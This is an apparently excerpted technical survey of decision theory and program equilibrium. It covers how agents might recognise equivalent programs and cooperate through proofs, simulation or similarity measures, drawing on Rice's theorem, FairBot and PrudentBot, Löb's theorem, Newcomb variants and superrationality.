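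### What Rice's theorem rules out

The proof turns a test for equivalence into a test for halting. Suppose S returns an output on at least one input, and someone has a procedure that decides whether any given program is equivalent to S. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does the following with its own input x:

1. Run A on i and throw away the result.
2. Run S on x and return whatever S returns.

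If A halts on i, T always reaches the second step and is equivalent to S. If A runs forever, T never returns anything and isn't equivalent to S. Applying the procedure to the text of T would therefore reveal whether A halts on i. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input. The same construction works for other behavioural properties, with a different program in place of S.

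The problem remains even if we consider only programs that always halt. Let T′ take a whole number x, run A on i for x steps, and return S's output for x if A is still running, or some other output if A has stopped. T′ always halts if S does, and it is equivalent to S exactly when A never halts on i. An agent can discover a difference between two programs that always halt by trying one input after another, but if there is no difference, the search never ends.

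The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes, is always right, and works on every program. An agent may still be able to prove that a particular S′ is equivalent to S. If it searches through all proofs in order, it will eventually find every equivalence provable in arithmetic, though it may search forever if there is no proof. Whoever wrote S′ could also supply the proof, which is usually much easier to check than to find. The theorem doesn't apply when there are finitely many inputs and a known limit on running time, because the agent can then try every input. It also allows an agent to be 90% sure that two programs are equivalent, which may be all that M needs.

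### Finite circuits

For bounded programs, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. One can rewrite a program that reads n bits and runs for a limited time as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Two circuits are equivalent if they agree on all 2ⁿ inputs. Checking every input takes about a million comparisons when n is 20, but when n is 300 there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

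Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For circuit equivalence, the certificate is an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and the computer checks it by running both circuits on that input. A "yes" answer has no certificate this simple.

"Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. Every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check translates into the question of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. That formula can be turned into a circuit and compared with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two circuits are equivalent exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A polynomial-time test for circuit equivalence would therefore prove that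 P = NP, and nobody has found one.

Unless every problem in coNP also has quickly checkable "yes" answers, in any proof system some equivalent circuits have no short proof of their equivalence. A copy of S with its variables renamed is far from this worst case. But if somebody has deliberately scrambled the copy, the agent can't assume that a short proof exists.

### Comparing the text

The simplest method is to check whether two programs have the same source code. Researchers have studied this and stronger methods in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004.

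CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is extremely fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each invented the program in the 1980s, but Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula in the theory of computable functions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two versions would have defected against each other. Designers could add a list of approved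 programs, but they would then have to anticipate each other's programs.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, observe that program equilibrium assumes rational designers and avoids the question of how the agent itself should reason. CliqueBot cooperates with its copies because its designer wrote that rule into it, whereas a UDT agent would have to work out for itself that cooperating is worthwhile.

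### Substituting equals for equals

If a world program calls S twice under the same name, even a causal decision theorist can see that both calls return the same thing. This is harder to recognize when the second call uses a different name. People working on UDT discussed whether an agent could find all such correlations just by running pieces of code and comparing their text.

Suppose f and g are programs that return whole numbers but take too long to run, and that one part of the world program computes f() + g() while another computes g() + f(). The agent can't run either expression, and their texts differ. But if it has proved that x + y = y + x for all whole numbers, it can rewrite one expression as the other and see that they match.

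The agent can in fact prove this equation by comparing code. Define addition by two rules:

P(m, 0) = m

P(m, n + 1) = P(m, n) + 1

Let A(m, n) be P(m + 1, n) and B(m, n) be P(m, n + 1). The rules for P then give A(m, 0) = m + 1 and A(m, n + 1) = A(m, n) + 1. They give the same rules for B, so A and B are the same function. The rules for P can therefore be restated. The result is 0 when both numbers are 0. When one number is 0, raising the other by 1 raises the result by 1, and raising both numbers by 1 always raises the result by 2. Swapping m and n leaves these rules unchanged, so P(m, n) = P(n, m).

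This amounts to mathematical induction, since it treats two functions as equal if they start from the same value and grow by the same rule. It also requires the auxiliary programs A and B, which do not appear in the world program. The agent has to invent them, and the method does not indicate which ones to try. Used to its full extent, substitution is a form of theorem proving.

If a UDT agent S proves that S′(X) = S(X), it can replace the call to S′ in a constant world program with a call to S and then consider different outputs for both together. But the agent may also be able to prove that S(X) = "give". If it substitutes "give" for S(X), S no longer appears in the world program and the agent has no output left to vary. The agent therefore needs to find the equations that connect S to other programs before it proves what S itself outputs.

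### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program may not need to know whether the other program is equivalent to it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. FairBot cannot be exploited as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

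Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. The result isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an infinite regress that ends in defection. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and reports that all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

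Take two versions of FairBot with different code. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". As before, □A means that A is provable in arithmetic. Arithmetic can prove each of the following lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, which is clear from their code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
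3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate. Each search therefore succeeds, and each player gets 3. The same theorem cost the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem.

The proof does not depend on the programs being alike. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided both systems include enough shared arithmetic to carry out the argument. FairBot is also in equilibrium with itself, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives step by step. If a player switches to a program that defects, FairBot cannot find a proof of cooperation, so it defects too and the player gets 1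 instead of 3.

Mutual defection and mutual cooperation might seem equally consistent, but which one occurs depends on how the rule is worded. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two CupodBots each prove that the other will defect, so both defect.

### PrudentBot, and cooperation without equivalence

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

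The second proof needs a stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in PA+1, which adds that assumption to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If it used Peano arithmetic for both searches, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

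The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, assuming no limit on proof length.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues think a program should take advantage of one that cooperates unconditionally, such as CooperateBot. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated into something much worse but didn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting people. Under UDT, S should also defect, but for a simpler reason. CooperateBot's output doesn't depend on S, so M should assign the same probability to its cooperation whatever S returns, and defecting therefore gives S higher expected utility.

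FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other but aren't equivalent, since they treat CooperateBot differently. FairBot and CooperateBot also cooperate with each other, although CooperateBot ignores its opponent. Mutual cooperation by proof therefore doesn't show that two programs are equivalent. Each program proves a single fact about what the other does in this game. Equivalence doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since two copies of DefectBot defect against each other.

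Barasz and colleagues define *modal agents* as programs whose choices depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. If arithmetic proves that two opponents always behave alike, a modal agent treats them alike, however different their code. CliqueBot doesn't always treat such opponents alike, so it isn't a modal agent.

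Equivalent programs can get different payoffs against opponents that do look at the text. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates *with FairBot*. This is also FairBot's condition, so the two programs return the same output for every opponent. Both therefore cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to FairBot's, but FairBot gets 3 and JustBot gets nothing.

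### When proofs have a maximum length

FairBot as described may have to search forever. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of fewer than k characters, and proved that two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. The result extends to a wide range of programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other program will cooperate. The two programs can have different code and different limits, as long as both limits are above some threshold.

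Nobody knows how high that threshold is. It depends on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof down. Critch thought it realistic that the length would grow only in proportion to that of the original proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a much weaker bound for a specific system, in which the length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough for the argument, which applies it only to proofs that are extremely short compared with k. They checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem shows that a large enough k exists but not how large it must be, and Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem.

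Bounded searches also raise a problem that the original FairBot doesn't have, because proving that a search will fail can take more symbols than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is true but has no proof within k symbols, even though proving it only requires showing that a search of that size finds nothing.

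This affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent's search fails against DefectBot. A bounded PrudentBot has no stronger proof system to use for this and can only raise its search limit. If both of its searches have the same limit, its cooperation with itself and with FairBot depends on an unsolved question: whether arithmetic can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length n. The programs cooperate if the proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise both defect. Barasz and colleagues had said that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", but it now seems that equal limits may not qualify. Giving the second search a much larger limit would presumably help, but would make the search even longer.

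CupodBot was easier to analyze. Duclaux and colleagues settled how it plays against the bounded FairBot by exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. This swap turns each program into the other and any proof in their system into another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite choices. Since FairBot cannot be exploited, it must defect, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

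### Proving a conditional

The programs so far look for proofs of what their opponent *will* do. M has to say what the other program would do if S returned a given output, and two other programs come closer to this. Both search for proofs of a conditional:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

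Only CIMCIC is safe, although the two rules look symmetrical. When CIMCIC finds its proof, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part of the conditional true, so the opponent must cooperate too. DIMCID defects when it finds its proof. That makes the "if" part false, so the conditional is true whatever the opponent does.

Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID always finds such a proof and therefore defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. The proof is another form of the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated in 2022 that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot, which shows how easily experts can miss a spurious proof when working by hand.

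UDT1 can't restrict itself to conditionals like CIMCIC's, because it also has to evaluate the outputs that it won't return.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. For a deterministic program that halts, the record of the run is a proof of its output.

ε-GroundedFairBot stops the regress of mutual simulation by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it runs its opponent against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, every program in the chain copies the one that cooperates outright, so both players cooperate with certainty. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version with ε = 1%. Against it, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, so defecting is much worse than cooperating. The program isn't quite unexploitable, but its losses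 are small.

Simulation has a large practical advantage over proof. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that one can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. A program that relies on simulation treats two opponents alike if they act alike, as a modal agent does, but it doesn't need a proof that they do.

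With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow without end. This is because if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.98 when ε = 1%. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes on a shortened sequence so that the programs it simulates run fewer levels.

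With this shared sequence, simulation can support almost all the payoffs that comparing text can. Tennenholtz showed that programs like CliqueBot can sustain any achievable payoffs in which each player gets at least the minimum the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues prove nearly the same result for their programs, but require each player to get strictly more than that minimum. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Which ones they can reach is an open question.

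### Incomplete information and fallible readers

All of this assumes that each program receives the other's exact code. LaVictoire and colleagues call this assumption artificial and answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives only the probabilities that it is facing each of eight known programs. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability above a threshold that represents its caution. "Transparency" is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

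When the caution level is 0.8 and information is based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. If programs require certainty, full cooperation requires full transparency. The exact figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about the matches that remains unsettled because the proof-length question is unsolved. But they fit the earlier calculation for UDT, in which the agent should cooperate once the probability of equivalence passes a threshold well below 1.

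Bounded proof searches are finite but far too long for anyone to run, so researchers work out their results by reasoning about the programs from outside. Such probabilities could come from this kind of reasoning, and AI systems can now do much of it. Duclaux and colleagues used language models to write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes an automated system that takes descriptions of strategies in ordinary language and proves how they play against each other. Given nine programs, it proved the outcomes of 40 of the 45 possible pairings without help.

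Language models can also judge a program by reading it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted strategies as Python code that could inspect the opponent's code before each move. On a separate test of reasoning about such programs, the best models scored above 85%. Reading a program is closer to what M has to do than a proof search is, since it gives a quick answer that may be wrong. These results are weaker evidence about disguised copies, because an author who scrambles a program is trying to defeat this kind of reading.

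## How alike must two programs be for one choice to count for both?

When S faces a single decision on input X, M only has to work out how another program's output would vary with what S returns on X. The two programs therefore don't have to match on every input, and a relation weaker than equivalence can be enough, as Dai allowed from the start.

### Dependence without sameness

Suppose S plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program, which cooperates with probability r if S cooperates and s if S defects. With the payoffs used earlier, S's expected payoff is 3r if it cooperates and 1 + 4s if it defects.

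| The other program | r | s | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns what S returns | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Returns the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Matches S on 90% of inputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Matches S on 60% of inputs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The program that returns the opposite of S's output never agrees with S, but S controls it as completely as it controls a copy. S should defect, and gets 5. A predictor in Newcomb's problem could run this program, reverse its answer, and do just as well as a predictor that runs S. The other program's output only needs to be a fixed function of S's. The function may also lose information. Suppose the first bit of S's output determines whether it takes one box, and the second determines which hand it uses. A predictor that computes only the first bit can still determine whether to fill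 the box, though it can't predict which hand S will use.

In the rows for partial agreement, M can't tell whether X is one of the inputs on which the programs match. If M could tell, r and s would go back to 1 and 0 if the programs match on X, or to 0 and 1 if they don't. Without that knowledge, S should cooperate only if the programs match on more than 5/7 of inputs, or about 71%.

Matching outputs on the actual input are not enough. If S cooperates with a program that always cooperates, their outputs match, but they would not match if S defected. M has to predict that the outputs will match whichever one S returns.

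Agreement rates can mislead for the same reason. Two unrelated programs that each defect 95% of the time make the same choice in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games, although neither choice depends on the other. Here r and s are both 0.05, so cooperating is worth 0.15 and defecting is worth 1.2.

### A predictor who only knows where you come from

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who knows almost nothing about the agent. Scots tend to take one box and the English both, so the predictor looks up the player's nationality and fills the box for Scots. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm but still does better than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would treat the connection as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. Since most ways of predicting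 people are like this, the theory would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

Several people who replied to MacAskill were willing to take both boxes here. One pointed out that no English player ever gets the million dollars. In terms of M, a player who knows their own nationality should set r equal to s, since their choice adds no information beyond what the predictor used. Ordinary conditional probability gives the same answer if we also condition on nationality.

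Abram Demski, who also replied, thought some dependence might remain. Suppose 10% of Scots, including the agent, take both boxes because they read a certain fairy tale as children. Imagining that the agent takes one box might then mean imagining that the whole 10% would. Demski suspected that this shift would be too small to change the prediction. But with the usual payoffs, taking one box is better as soon as r − s exceeds 0.001, so a 1-in-500 chance that the shift changes the prediction would be enough.

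MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistic and a prediction. In his example, a lesion both inclines people to take one box and causes money to be in it. Over a series of cases, the lesion gradually becomes more like a person making predictions. At some point functional decision theory must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski answered that any theory that maximises expected utility has switches like this, because a tiny change can always alter which of two nearly equal options is better.

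The answer works for UDT if r − s rises smoothly along the series. The options are worth the same when r − s is 0.001, so an agent that switches slightly too early or too late loses almost nothing. The answer works less well for a theory that relies on a single causal graph, because the graph either has an arrow from the decision to the prediction or doesn't.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a machine runs?

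In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that a functional decision theorist cooperates with a twin because both run the same algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which physical systems run the same algorithm.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how somebody interprets them. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so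 would the number of boxes the agent should take.

Computer scientists have trouble defining "same algorithm" even for programs written in a fixed notation. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no way of grouping programs into classes, with each class counted as one algorithm, captures the intuitive idea. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where every program is its own algorithm and one where all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm. The second would merge Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in very different ways. The paper calls any choice between these extremes "really a subjective decision".

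Some definitions written for particular purposes are stricter. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) requires equivalent algorithms to have the same internal states and to behave alike in every possible situation. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) gives a criterion based on the structure of the instructions. Programs that meet this criterion compute the same function in the same number of steps, but some programs that do so still count as different algorithms. The criterion is only meant as a reasonable approximation.

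UDT doesn't need any of these definitions. If S sorts a list with Quicksort and a predictor computes the result with Mergesort, the prediction depends on S's output in the way that M requires, even though the algorithms differ. Whether two programs compute the same function is a precise question, but by Rice's theorem no method can answer it in every case.

This does not yet answer MacAskill, who extends the objection to any claim that one physical process's output depends on another's. A function needs inputs and outputs, and someone has to specify which physical events those are. But in a decision problem the payoffs largely settle this. Suppose the predictor's machine uses the foreign convention and drops a million dollars into the box when its screen shows a minus sign. M needs to know how likely the money is to be in the box if S takes one box, and how likely if S takes both. Neither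 probability depends on what the minus sign means. Another commenter made a similar point by imagining a simulation that returns "deux boîtes" where the agent returns "two boxes". The two are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns one into the other, and their differences in wording, weight or power consumption don't affect the problem.

MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. If so, supposing a different choice would mean supposing a different economy, which is clearly irrelevant to the boxes. One reply is that anyone can match a complicated system to S's run by choosing the translation afterwards, but only if they know S's output. The translation doesn't specify what the economy would do if S returned something else, so M would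 set r equal to s for the economy.

That reply depends on M assigning sensible conditional probabilities, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. Demski agreed that a good account mustn't have side effects like the one on the economy, and called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. Demski also argued that we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to determine whether an organism is suffering. That argument will only persuade people who already think suffering depends on which computation is running. UDT starts from world programs, so for UDT the question about the calculators is how to translate physics into programs.

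### Locating oneself by source code

Suppose M does find every program related to S. Vanessa Kosoy argues in *Identity and quining in UDT* that an agent that locates itself this way will still miss out on money in some problems. In her "UDT anti-Newcomb problem", Omega fills the boxes by simulating what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT player recognises its own program in the simulation, takes one box, and gets $1,000,000, while any other player can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. A UDT agent that expected to face this problem would rewrite itself as a non-UDT agent if it could.

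Kosoy thinks the agent uses too little information to define itself. If a programmer builds an AI and puts it in a robot, the AI seems to have no reason to identify with something elsewhere that merely has the same code. The AI should also use information about its origin.

To formalise this, Kosoy introduces a program, the *precursor*, that outputs the agent, the *successor*. The precursor might stand for a human programmer or an earlier version of the AI. An ordinary UDT agent considers what would happen if its own source code computed a certain input-output mapping. Kosoy's successor considers what would happen if the precursor had output a program that computes that mapping. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates a UDT agent regardless of what the precursor outputs, so the successor takes both boxes.

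The simplest version of this has a flaw. If Omega instead simulates an agent that follows Kosoy's new rule, a successor with enough computing power may suspect that the precursor would output an agent that reasons like the simulation. That restores the correlation, and the successor may take one box after all. Kosoy therefore has the successor imagine that the precursor outputs a lookup table, which lists an answer for every input and so shares no reasoning with the simulation. For realistic inputs the table would be astronomically large, so in the more practical version the successor searches for the best program within a time limit, ignoring the input it has received, and then runs that program for the time that remains.

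In the comments, KnaveOfAllTrades objected that one can construct a problem to defeat any algorithm, such as a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run the algorithm. Kosoy replied that the beam responds to the algorithm itself, whereas in the anti-Newcomb problem a player's payoff depends only on which boxes it takes. No theory can do well in every possible world, but one might do well in every problem of this narrower kind.

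The construction also applies to whatever decision theory turns out to be correct, which Kosoy calls XDT. If Omega simulates XDT, Kosoy expects XDT to take both boxes.

| Player | Omega simulates UDT | Omega simulates XDT |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| XDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Another commenter, Manfred, asked why XDT shouldn't take one box when it knows that Omega is simulating XDT, since a million dollars is more than a thousand. Kosoy answered that the correct theory is the one a rational precursor should build. The precursor can't change what XDT does, so the box will be empty and no successor can get more than $1,000. Manfred's version of XDT would get more money than Kosoy's, but a player that took both boxes in the same problem would get even more. They disagree about whether to compare possible outputs of XDT, as Manfred does, or possible players with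 Omega's simulation held fixed, as Kosoy does.

Kosoy said that agents who locate themselves by origin would cooperate with their copies if their precursors were symmetric, since one precursor's output then determines the other's. They would also cooperate if Omega had copied the successor after its creation. But they wouldn't treat a copy that arose by coincidence as part of themselves.

Dai connected this to the problem of designers who build disguised defectors, and gave the example of a human-built AI that meets an alien AI in space. Each chooses whether to build up its weapons, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Under Kosoy's rule, whether the human-built AI cooperates depends on how strongly it thinks its human designer's reasoning correlates with the alien designer's. The remedy therefore still leaves the question of how alike two reasoners have to be, but now about the designers,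 who are probably much less alike than the programs they build.

### A predictor that is right by accident

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case in which a program and its designer seem to have different goals. The case uses a very long but finite list of N numbered programs. Omega draws one at random and runs it as if it were playing against itself. If that program takes one box, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the first box. The second box always holds $1,000. The player is also a program from the list, and it receives its own number and the number of the program Omega drew.

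Suppose the player sees two equal numbers. Omega has run this very program on this very input, so the situation looks like the standard Newcomb problem and the program should apparently take one box. Now consider the programmer who has to choose a player in advance. Program p1 takes one box when the numbers are equal and otherwise takes both, while p2 always takes both. If Omega draws p1, then p1 gets $1,000,000 and p2 gets $1,001,000. Whatever else Omega draws, they get the same amount. So the programmer should choose p2, though its advantage is only $1,000/N on average. (One reader regretted spending an hour on a puzzle with such tiny stakes.)

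In most puzzles of this kind, three ways of thinking lead to the same choice: following the best policy, controlling every instance of one's function, and considering whether one is the simulation. In this puzzle, only following the best policy recommends taking both boxes. The post treats that approach as the closest to what UDT means, and presents the conflict as a reason to be less confident in UDT.

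Martín Soto argues in a comment that the two answers use different probability distributions. Before Omega draws, the player's program has no connection with the program in the simulation, so Omega isn't predicting anything and the player should take both boxes. After the player learns that the numbers are equal, Omega is a perfect predictor and the player should take only one. The same dynamic inconsistency appears in the counterfactual mugging. Soto adds that for any policy a program might follow, the list contains an "evil twin" that does the opposite, and Omega is just as likely to draw it. If the program changed its policy to treat that twin differently, the new policy would have an evil twin too.

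The twin shows that the answer also depends on which programs M treats as varying with S. Suppose S is the player, and the list contains a program T that computes what S does with equal numbers and then does the opposite. The table gives S's payoff in the two draws where its choice matters.

| Omega draws | S takes one box on equal numbers | S takes both |
|---|---|---|
| S | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
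| T | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Total | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

If M holds T fixed, only the first row depends on S's choice, and taking one box is better by $999,000/N. A UDT1 agent would then take one box even though it hasn't updated on anything. If M lets T vary with S, taking both boxes is better by $1,000/N, which is the programmer's answer. So refusing to update isn't enough to get the policy the post attributes to UDT. M also has to recognise programs that do the opposite of S, as well as those that do the same. Another commenter made much the same point, saying the argument for one box "is cheating a little" because it assumes the player can increase the number of one-boxers on the list.

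*Lucky Omega Problem* restates the puzzle as a prisoner's dilemma. A programmer writes a general-purpose agent to play Omega's games and sends it in every time. Omega draws an opponent at random and truthfully tells the agent whether the opponent has the same source code. The opponent is always told "yes", whatever the truth is. This time the agent hears "yes". Causal decision theory recommends cooperating, because an agent that hears "yes" is almost certainly the opponent. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, but the programmer's best policy is to defect. Even according to the theories that recommend cooperating, the programmer would have done better to send a program that always defects.

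Soto replied that the programmer wants an agent that cooperates if we assume the agent hears "yes", but without that assumption doesn't want an agent that cooperates on hearing "yes". Soto thinks the choice between these standpoints is "totally up for grabs", and leans towards updating. A second commenter thought UDT's answer was right and saw nothing strange about it. Kosoy's rule also gives the programmer's answer, because the opponent matches only by coincidence.

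When asked whether this meant refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging, Soto said it depends on which fact Omega uses in place of a coin. Soto would refuse if the fact were 1 + 1 = 2, but would probably pay if it were a sufficiently complex mathematical statement, because Soto would identify with a recent self who didn't yet know the answer.

### Superrationality

The idea that similar reasoners should cooperate is older than UDT. Douglas Hofstadter called it *superrationality* in 1983. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* presents a version of Hofstadter's thought experiment in which 20 people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by answering D, but they get $38 each if everyone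 answers C and $5 each if everyone answers D.

Let d be the amount by which answering C raises the probability that each of the others answers C. Answering C then brings in an extra 19 × $2 × d = $38d on average but gives up $5, so it is better when d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. For exact copies d is 1, but it is hard to say what d is for strangers.

Oesterheld distinguishes two possible reasons for thinking that d is large. The letter might tell the participants that they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one. Or, as in Hofstadter's original, it might tell them that they are all highly rational. The argument then is that there is one rational answer, so the others will decide whatever a rational participant decides. This is the weaker reason, because experts on rational choice disagree about this problem, and two excellent reasoners can follow different decision theories.

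Oesterheld accepts the argument for cooperating when the participants think similarly enough, but thinks it rarely matters between people on Earth. We usually have other evidence about how people will behave, so we learn less from our own choice. Suppose you are equally likely to answer C or D, and 95% sure that each of the others will answer C. Even if they are certain to answer C when you do, the probability that each answers C when you answer D must be at least 0.9. The difference, d, is therefore at most 0.1, which is too low. Oesterheld also notes that people have other ways to secure cooperation that work through ordinary causes, and that evolution doesn't seem to have made us strongly superrational.

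With more participants, a smaller d is enough to break even. If each C benefited 1,000 other people, d would only need to be 0.0025. This is why Oesterheld applies superrationality to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain vast numbers of similar reasoners, most of whom could never interact. Even a weak correlation might then justify helping them. But the argument works only if d is positive on average across all these reasoners, and nobody can check that by observing them.

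### Likeness as a number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues study programs that can observe how similar they are. Two people, called principals, each submit a program to play a game for them. Before choosing, each program sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are, possibly with random noise. This requires much less openness than program games in which each player reads the other's code.

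In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player G, and defecting gives the defector 1. Each principal submits a threshold for their program. Each program is then given a difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if this difference is no larger than its own threshold. With thresholds of ½ and ¾, the gap is ¼, so the first program cooperates with probability ¼ and the second with probability ½.

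If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers their threshold to 1 − x, for some x up to ½. The gap is now x. Their own program cooperates with probability 1 − 2x and the other with probability 1 − x, so the principal who made the change gets

G(1 − x) + 2x = G − (G − 2)x.

When G is 3, this is 3 − x, so making one's program less cooperative doesn't increase one's payoff. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever G is at least 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, with both thresholds at 0 or below.

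Oesterheld and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the other could force on them, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single number can therefore support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. However, the measure may have to be quite contrived, and some measures even support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only two-thirds of the time. For a class of symmetric games that includes this prisoner's dilemma, they rule out such lopsided results if the measure is symmetric, is smallest for exact copies, and meets one further condition. The players then get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

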